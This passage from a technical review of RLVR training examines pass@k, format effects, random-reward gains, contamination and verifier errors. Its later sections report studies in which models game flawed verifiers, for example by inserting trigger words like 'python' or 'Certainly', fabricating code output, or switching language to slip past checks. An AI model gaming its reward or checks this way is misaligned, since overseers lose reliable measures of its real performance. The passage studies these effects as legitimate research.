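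This transfer is much narrower than in mathematics, where training on one algebra problem raised scores in every subject. Perhaps most mathematics questions rely on the same habits, which Qwen already had, such as working in steps and finishing with a single answer, while a sorting puzzle has little in common with a number grid.

### More frequent solutions or new ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR does more than elicit existing abilities. RLVR-trained models beat their base models when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ was large. The team concluded that current RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding fundamentally new ones.

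It is plausible that the gain comes from ability the model already had, since training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal result that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a more precise version from a controlled setting. A run learned a new action only after enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded, and the researchers could calculate the required number before training.

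Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always picked its most probable next word, but got right after training. When they instead sampled answers from the model from before this training, it solved 23.5% of the problems on average in one attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. All of these problems were therefore already within its reach, although they were easy.

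Some of the evidence that the model already had the ability is weaker than presented. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls it "decisive" that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. But the test had 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 is a difference of one problem.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A base model can overtake a trained one at large $k$ even if training was very useful. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 53%. The trained model is much better when it gets one attempt, but much worse when 64 answers can be checked and the best one kept. The crossover therefore shows that training made some rare solutions rarer, not that the model learned nothing.

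Pass@k also can't establish that a problem was beyond the base model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that includes almost everything, because a model that samples from its full range of next words gives every possible text some tiny probability. In practice the question is how rare a solution is. If a model fails $k$ independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as

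$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

at 95% confidence. That is about 5% after 64 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. One-problem training draws that many rollouts in a single step, so a solution that a pass@64 test misses could easily turn up.

A model is also more likely to get a problem right by luck as $k$ grows. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would get 64% of them right at least once in 1,024 attempts. One remedy is to count an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also valid. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that RLVR often shows larger gains on this stricter measure. However, a valid-looking argument may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

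### Evidence that RLVR can add abilities

The best reply to Yue and colleagues is that abilities can build on each other. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do, which lets it complete long chains of reasoning that it previously couldn't. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time. For practical purposes the solution is new, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

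Longer training gives this process more time. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer than usual and limits how far the model drifts, with periodic resets. Its developers reported that the trained model found solutions they couldn't get by sampling the base model, and that the gains were largest where the base model was weak at the start.

Broader training also helps. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on the full puzzle set raised Qwen's score on SynLogic from 1.5% to 42.6%, even though its pass@k there had been low and training on one puzzle had produced no gain. The improvement is hard to attribute to formatting, since training with the format reward left the score at 1.5%. It might still partly reflect the model more often producing solutions that it previously found only rarely.

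*KARL* (2026) extends the claim to agents, which work through a task in many steps. After three rounds of training, GLM 4.5 Air did better with two attempts than the untrained model did with 16. The researchers also treat newly solved prompts as direct evidence of new abilities. But they counted a prompt as unsolved after only 16 failures, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. The eightfold reduction in attempts is a clearer result than the claim about new abilities.

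*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when a model never solves a problem, rewards become informative only with some external structure. The partial solutions that Zhu and Han gave their model are one example. According to the survey of reward modelling, distillation from a stronger model also brings in new knowledge, so it raises pass@k at large $k$, which standard RLVR does not.

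None of these positive results comes from reward alone on a few tasks. ProRL and the SynLogic result depend on much longer or broader training, so they don't conflict with the view that training on one problem mostly elicits abilities the model already had.

### Answer format and measured transfer

Formatting can also make mathematics training appear to improve performance in other subjects. A program usually extracts the answer from the model's text, and RLVR can teach the model to put the answer where the program searches for it.

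Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this matters by scoring the same outputs twice. The first scoring used answer extractors copied from public code, most of which look for a box. The second used one new extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or stated in the text. If the two scorings report gains $g_{\text{rep}}$ and $g_{\text{fix}}$, then

$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

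Across four pairs of 7B models, before and after RLVR, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the new one. Pooled over all the comparisons, format accounted for 82% of the gain, or 77% when language models read the responses instead. Prompting the models to box their answers only reduced the format share from 82% to 79%.

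Whether a gain appears at all can depend on the choice of extractor. On one set of answers to ARC's harder questions, from Qwen2.5-7B and its RLVR-trained version, the gain was 30.6 points with two extractors that read only boxed answers, 9.8 with Lyu's extractor, and 1.0 with another that also reads letters in the text. Yet another extractor gave a loss of 1.8 points.

The 82% format share can't be assumed for all reported transfer. Lyu generated new outputs and applied some extractors to tests that the extractors' developers hadn't used them for. The four pairs come from one family of releases, and three of them start from Qwen models. On a 32B model trained with a different recipe, the format share was 2.1%, because its base model already boxed its answers when asked. The result also doesn't apply to open-ended mathematics, where both the base and trained models boxed nearly every answer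 they gave.

Still, formatting can distort results like the one-problem transfer reported by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, since they involve small Qwen models and multiple-choice tests. The rise of about eight points on ARC's easier questions is well within the range that a change of extractor can produce. Formatting might also explain why training on thousands of mathematics problems lowered some multiple-choice scores, if the model learned to box a value instead of a letter. Rescoring the saved outputs with a second extractor would test both ideas without new training.

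Tu and colleagues identify other ways that evaluations can overstate gains. Some papers give the trained model more attempts than the base model, or average over different numbers of samples. When they reran published models under standard conditions, the AIME 2024 scores differed from the published ones by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and 6.14 points for Polaris-7B.

Trained models also leave fewer questions unanswered, which raises the number of correct answers even if the model knows nothing new. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and the RL-trained DeepSeek-R1 left 81. R1's accuracy on the extra questions it attempted was modest. But R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both models answered, at 34.6% compared with 27.5%, so attempting more questions explains only part of its improvement.

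## Why do random and incorrect rewards sometimes raise scores?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points with rewards that depended only on a coin flip. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, from a starting score of 49.4%. The team used GRPO for 300 steps in each run and changed only the rule for giving rewards:

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
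|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, the team kept only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded only that answer. They also repeated one-problem training with the sail problem, and scores rose by 26.0 points, less than five points more than with random rewards.

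General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with format and incorrect rewards. But on Llama and OLMo2 models, random and incorrect rewards nearly always left scores flat or lowered them, and the OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. A good explanation has to account for both the gains on Qwen models and the usual lack of gains on Llama and OLMo2 models.

### Habits the model already had

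Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers. It had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output itself. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with format, incorrect or random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. With correct rewards, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

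To test whether code caused the gain, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, they withheld the reward from any answer that contained code. The format reward then stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised the MATH500 score as much as before. Code therefore explains only part of the gain, and less repetition may explain some of the rest.

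The team suggests that the incorrect reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones. It was also partly a format reward, since a model's answer had to be readable to match the wrong answer.

The model's starting score also depended on the prompt. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with irrelevant placeholder text raised the MATH500 score by 19.4 points. If meaningless text can produce nearly the same gain as random rewards, much of the gain from random rewards probably comes from moving the model away from a poor default way of answering.

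### How a coin flip can move a model

None of this explains why an uninformative reward would favour useful habits. Suppose ten of a group's 16 rollouts use code, and eight of the 16 earn a reward by chance. Each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +1, and each unrewarded one gets −1. On average, five of the ten code rollouts are rewarded, so their advantages cancel out. If six are rewarded, the advantages add up to +2 for the code rollouts and −2 for the rollouts without code, so the update favours code. It is equally likely that only four are rewarded, in which case the update disfavours code. A single run can therefore drift a long way towards or away from code, even though the expected advantage of every rollout is zero.

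Shao and colleagues proposed that a feature of GRPO called clipping gives this drift a direction. GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, eight in their setup. Let $R$ be a token's current probability (a token is a word or part of one) divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Clipping ignores a positive advantage once $R$ exceeds 1.2, and a negative one once $R$ falls below 0.8. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel out between those limits, but only one kind remains outside them:

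$$\text{expected gradient} = \mu \times \begin{cases} +\nabla R & \text{if } R < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le R \le 1.2 \\ -\nabla R & \text{if } R > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ is a positive constant and $\nabla R$ is the direction that makes the token more likely. Clipping therefore pulls tokens back towards their earlier probability, but it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, which is impossible. Likely tokens can therefore keep rising, which makes the model's most common behaviour even more common. This helps Qwen2.5-Math, whose most common behaviour is a good one, but doesn't help a model that lacks such a behaviour.

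When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, using three different methods, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores. However, results without clipping varied a lot between random seeds, and some runs still improved. The researchers left the exact mechanism to future work in the paper's first version, but present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and nearly the same settings, but got the opposite result. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the team calculated that the ordinary reward term is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because with random rewards the ordinary term averages out over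 many rollouts, while a small bias can accumulate. But both teams saw scores rise without clipping in some runs, so clipping can't be necessary for the gain.

### Less random output and a strong starting model

Another explanation is that training makes the model's output less random, which helps if its most likely answers are usually right. Chen and colleagues found that clipping does reduce entropy, a measure of this randomness, when rewards are random. But scores can improve without lower entropy. They also rose when training without clipping increased entropy, and the entropy-only run on the sail problem raised the MATH500 score by making the output more random. Lower entropy doesn't guarantee a gain either, since Chen and colleagues found a case in which a model became more certain of worse answers.

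Chen and colleagues instead emphasise how strong the model is on its training problems. If $n$ of a group's $G$ rollouts are correct, they calculate that random rewards cost the correct rollouts, on average, a total of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in reward, measured relative to the group's mean. In a group of 16, that is 4 when eight rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. They argue that strong models lose less and are therefore more likely to improve.

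This argument has a gap, because the loss is also 1.75 when only two rollouts are correct. More importantly, $n(G-n)/G$ equals the total that the correct rollouts would get from a perfect reward, so a coin-flip reward removes the entire signal on average, for strong and weak models alike. The team adds that in strong models a smaller share of the loss comes from groups where rewards for wrong answers outnumber missed rewards for right ones. That might make training less harmful, but it doesn't explain why scores rise.

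The experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. That run broke down around step 150, but the model made similar gains with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement when it was trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, while the same Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training. The effect therefore also occurs outside Qwen models, and it depends on both the model and the difficulty of the training problems.

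### Memorised test problems

Random rewards may also help a model recall test answers that it saw during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked six benchmarks for this kind of contamination with the word-for-word completion test described earlier, again using the first 60% of each problem:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
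| MATH500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, a newer test.

The size of the gains fits this pattern. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

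Wu, Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on new, randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. The answers were long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so the reward gave partial credit for being close. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random and incorrect rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and these faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding answers for being wrong quickly ruined the model's performance.

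The team concluded that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH500. The completion test is convincing evidence of contamination, but the arithmetic test is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains. The long-decimal arithmetic problems were new to the model, but they are also a different kind of task from competition mathematics. Habits that help on MATH500, such as writing out a method in code, may not help a model that has to do every calculation itself. Random rewards also helped Qwen on the Operation puzzles described earlier, which it couldn't complete from memory.

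The contamination explanation also has to account for why random rewards would bring out memorised answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to clipping, since a memorised answer consists of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. But scores can rise without clipping, so their account has the same problem as the clipping explanation.

### Looking for memorisation inside the model

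In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling answers after training with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Qwen got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text around them, as one would expect if it were recalling the answers.

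To find the layers responsible, the team swapped activity between the trained and untrained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the results pointed to layers 18 to 20. The team then restored part of these layers' weights to their values from before training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH500 questions that the team classed as leaked because the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. Restoring layers 21 and 22 instead lowered accuracy by six points. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% in every version of the test.

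In a more selective test, a detector flagged questions that seemed to trigger recall, and the team weakened the relevant neurons only for those questions. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH500 questions that the model had newly answered correctly, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again. It flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

These results suggest that recall contributes to the gain, but they probably don't show that it explains most of the gain. In the selective test, 109 of the 128 newly correct answers stayed correct, although the intervention only halved the neurons' activity and may have left some recall intact. The definition of a leaked question is also loose. A model can start getting a question right for reasons other than recall, such as finishing its solution or making fewer slips, and the untrained model already got 78% of the supposedly leaked MATH500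 questions right in the layer test. Newly correct answers are also likely to be borderline, so almost any disturbance would affect them more than answers the model gets right reliably. Yan and colleagues treat Minerva as contaminated, but Qwen could complete only 0.4% of Minerva's truncated problems.

### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to measure what a model is ready to learn. They trained saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its pretraining, mostly on newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems. They tested each copy with both correct and random rewards, and found three stages:

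- Early in pretraining, neither reward helped. The average gains were about half a point.
- Near the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3.
- Shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more selective and task-focused data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

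Memorised test answers can't explain the last result, because the problems were new. Mid-training may still have made the model familiar with this type of problem.

The gains varied widely across runs and checkpoints. The 26.8-point average came mainly from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. This variation helps explain why Shao and colleagues saw no such gain on OLMo2, and it means that one run on one checkpoint is weak evidence about a whole model family.

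Mao and colleagues also tested the idea that strong models benefit because they write more correct rollouts. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, and trained both on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. On rollouts from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Rollout quality therefore can't be the whole explanation. The second comparison is weak, though, because one of the 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points.

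In one experiment, the team replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the team removed the instruction as well, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version of the prompts contained a math problem the model could learn to solve. The model may have learned to apply skills it already had when it sees such an instruction, or simply to produce answers more reliably, a possibility the team also raises.

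Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, which makes them a useful probe. Mao and colleagues prove that if no training decision depends on the checker, replacing it with any other checker leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. This result applies to the average gain but not to the best run, because choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers. Nor does it apply to the best checkpoint when that is chosen by test score, as in the one-problem experiments.

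No single explanation accounts for all of these results, and Gupta and Joshi report that researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Most plausibly, random updates can shift a model between ways of answering that it already has, which raises the score when its default is poor and a small change is enough to reach a better one. Clipping and memorised answers may both make this more likely for Qwen on MATH500.

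### Judging a reward by the score it produces

A rising score doesn't prove that the reward was right. If a bug had replaced every reward with a coin flip, a team training Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still have seen a 21-point gain and concluded that the reward worked. The gain from the sail problem is also hard to interpret, because a slightly wrong answer key produced a large improvement in a model that also improves with random rewards. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running such rewards as a control. The difference between the gains from the real reward and the control is better evidence about the reward than the total gain, but each needs several runs because results vary between seeds.

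Training can also raise a model's score while damaging the model in ways that accuracy alone doesn't show. Qwen's perplexity on the full text of MATH500 problems rose while its accuracy improved.

Qwen's tolerance of bad rewards on MATH500 does not justify using a carelessly designed reward elsewhere. The same model gained little from random rewards on new arithmetic problems, and some OLMo checkpoints got worse. Random rewards are also unusually mild because they give the model nothing to exploit. A verifier that is usually right but has one systematic flaw can do far more harm.

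Rewarding the word "python" raised scores in one experiment and lowered them in another. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the word, and its MATH500 score rose because writing code happened to help. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

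## When does a verifier error only slow training, and when does it change what is learned?

A verifier that makes random mistakes can still separate good answers from bad ones on average. Let $a$ be its false-positive rate, the chance that it rewards a bad answer, and $b$ its false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a good one. A good answer then earns an average reward of $1-b$ and a bad answer earns $a$, so the gap between them is

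$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

This is Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin flip.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$. Good answers get an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.2, which are 0.35 above and below the mean of 0.55. With a perfect verifier these differences would be 0.5, so the push towards good answers is 70% as strong, which matches $J = 0.7$. If instead $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, then $J = -0.1$. Good answers now get an average reward of 0.5 and bad ones 0.6, so training makes bad answers more common through a weak push that a long run repeats thousands of times.

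This calculation assumes that all bad answers are equally likely to be accepted and all good answers are equally likely to be rejected. That is true of random errors but not of systematic ones.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. If $p$ is the share of a model's answers to a question that are bad, their simplest model gives

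$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, [p(1-p)]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. Everything except $J$ is positive. The sign of $J$ therefore decides whether bad answers die out or take over, and its size affects only the speed.

To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed the verdicts of the tests. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs:

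| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 12.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16 |

The direction of every result fits the theory, but the collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly complete for a verifier so close to chance. Rad and colleagues suggest that as a model deteriorates, it may write longer answers that hit the length limit and automatically score zero, which pushes $J$ down further.

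It is less certain that random errors only slow training. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. The theory also predicts a worse final result if training includes a KL penalty, because the model settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards its starting point. A smaller $J$ then leaves the model with permanently more bad answers. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

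Rad and colleagues also conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives, because accuracy at $J = 0.3$ was 14.6% with only false positives and 16.0% with only false negatives. Their theory of late training implies the opposite, although they say this result supports it. In that theory, the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ when there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to $1/t$ when there are.

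The equation does explain the result when applied to the start of training, when the model got 87% of its answers wrong. With only false negatives, about 4% of answers earned a reward, so $\sigma$ was about 0.19 and $J/\sigma$ about 1.6. With only false positives, 74% earned one, and $J/\sigma$ was about 0.7. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, but in the same direction. GRPO amplifies rare rewards, and with only false negatives, every reward went to a correct answer. By the same formula, false negatives become the more harmful error once the model is right more than half the time, so the finding may apply only to tasks that the model usually fails.

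Two verifiers with the same error rates can also train a model differently if their errors are grouped differently. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. They flipped 10% of the test results in several ways:

| What they flipped together | Best validation reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 |
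| All results for a whole group of answers | 0.891 |
| One test's results across a whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, they cancel out another 10% on average, leaving 80% of the signal. Flipping the rewards of individual answers scrambles the ranking within a group. For example, if all eight answers are right, flipping all their rewards produces no update, but flipping one gives a correct answer an advantage of −2.65. Most of these settings had only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

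With whole-group flips, the reward late in training stayed within one point of the error-free runs at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The loss at 20% could be larger than one point, since the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem came up, and they say their results do not establish robustness to persistent biases. In another run that suggests why this matters, they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The reward from this judge kept rising, while the reward from the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the reward from the real tests reached 0.871.

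### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built systematic errors into a verifier on purpose, including the "python" error mentioned earlier. Their tasks were sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using a variant of GRPO. With a correct verifier, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. The errors had three kinds of effect:

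| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random acceptances or rejections | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

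The models learned to avoid the false negatives. When the verifier rejected English, almost no answer earned a reward at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its English. Accuracy then rose almost as usual. False negatives do more harm when a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, because the model then gets no reward to learn from in that subject. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which fixing the false negatives of an ordinary rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

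False positives had worse effects because the models learned to produce them. When the verifier accepted answers that were close enough, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so learning stalled.

J does not predict these results. Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems, and 5% of its answers, right or wrong, contain the word "python". A verifier that accepts every answer containing the word, and otherwise judges correctly, has $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0$. J is 0.95, so the equation predicts nearly normal learning. But an answer with the word always earns 1, while an answer without it earns 0.2 on average, and training can make a word more common more easily than it can make answers correct. As the word spreads, the verifier accepts more wrong answers and J falls towards 0. Since $b$ is zero, J never becomes negative, so even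 updating J during training would not predict a collapse.

Whether accuracy levels off or collapses depends on what else changes along with the trigger. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and then made up its output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

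$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a correct verifier would give answer $y$. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

The team then tried many three-word triggers on OLMo. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a positive advantage became more common along with correct answers, and accuracy again levelled off. Rare triggers with a negative advantage did no harm, because correct rewards elsewhere made them even rarer before they could spread.

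A verifier with a lower error rate can even lead to lower final accuracy. The verifier that accepted close answers allowed them to be slightly too high or too low. When the team removed one side of this range, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. This is likely because a one-sided range rewards consistent over- or underestimation.

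### Weak tests in an existing coding benchmark

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers, and the flaws in real verifiers may be harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied flaws that MBPP already has. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks with two rewards. One used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, while the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP.

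To locate the false positives before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model. A task's "leakiness" was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. Leakiness predicted fairly well where wrong programs would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks that this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

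The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had little effect on ability. After 400 steps, the model trained on them was 0.20 points behind the other model on held-out problems, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives barely changed, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% late in training. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in this share, although a modest increase could have gone undetected in the Llama-3.2-1B runs.

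Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. Untrained models wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Training also did not converge on one trick. In the largest recurring source of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. Wrong programs that passed the tests earned the same reward as correct ones. Unlike the word "python", a bug that gets past three tests on one task is unlikely to help on the next.

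The result is only partly reassuring because training raised accuracy on held-out MBPP tasks by just 2.3 to 2.9 points, which left little improvement for the weak tests to reduce. The errors were also less serious than they first appear, since only 47.57% of the false positives were wrong programs. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

### Wrong answer keys

Some of the strongest claims that RLVR tolerates bad labels come from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with only 30% reversed. Shao and colleagues reported a 24.1-point gain from rewarding incorrect answers, which seemed to show even greater tolerance.

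Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute these claims in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the dataset after a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual review.

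Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH500 than when trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than when trained with a reward for any answer in the right format. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. When the labels were random numbers, the model did worse than before training.

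These results weaken the earlier claim but don't overturn it. Shao and colleagues had found a five-point gap between correct and incorrect rewards on MATH500, and the gap grew to nine points with the cleaned data. The model trained on wrong labels still beat the untrained one when each had one attempt, but did worse when each had several. Wrong labels therefore removed the part of the gain that depends on correctness, but not the part that comes from format and existing habits.

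Zhu and Kang's evidence from real annotation errors is more relevant to most training runs. They corrected the sample mentioned earlier of 600 database-query examples from the BIRD dataset. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

These errors did much more damage than MBPP's weak tests, partly because a wrong answer key rejects the right answer every time. On that question, $b = 1$ and $J = -a$, however accurate the other keys are. A weak test suite usually still accepts right programs, so $b$ stays low and $J$ stays positive on each task. The BIRD sample also had far more errors.

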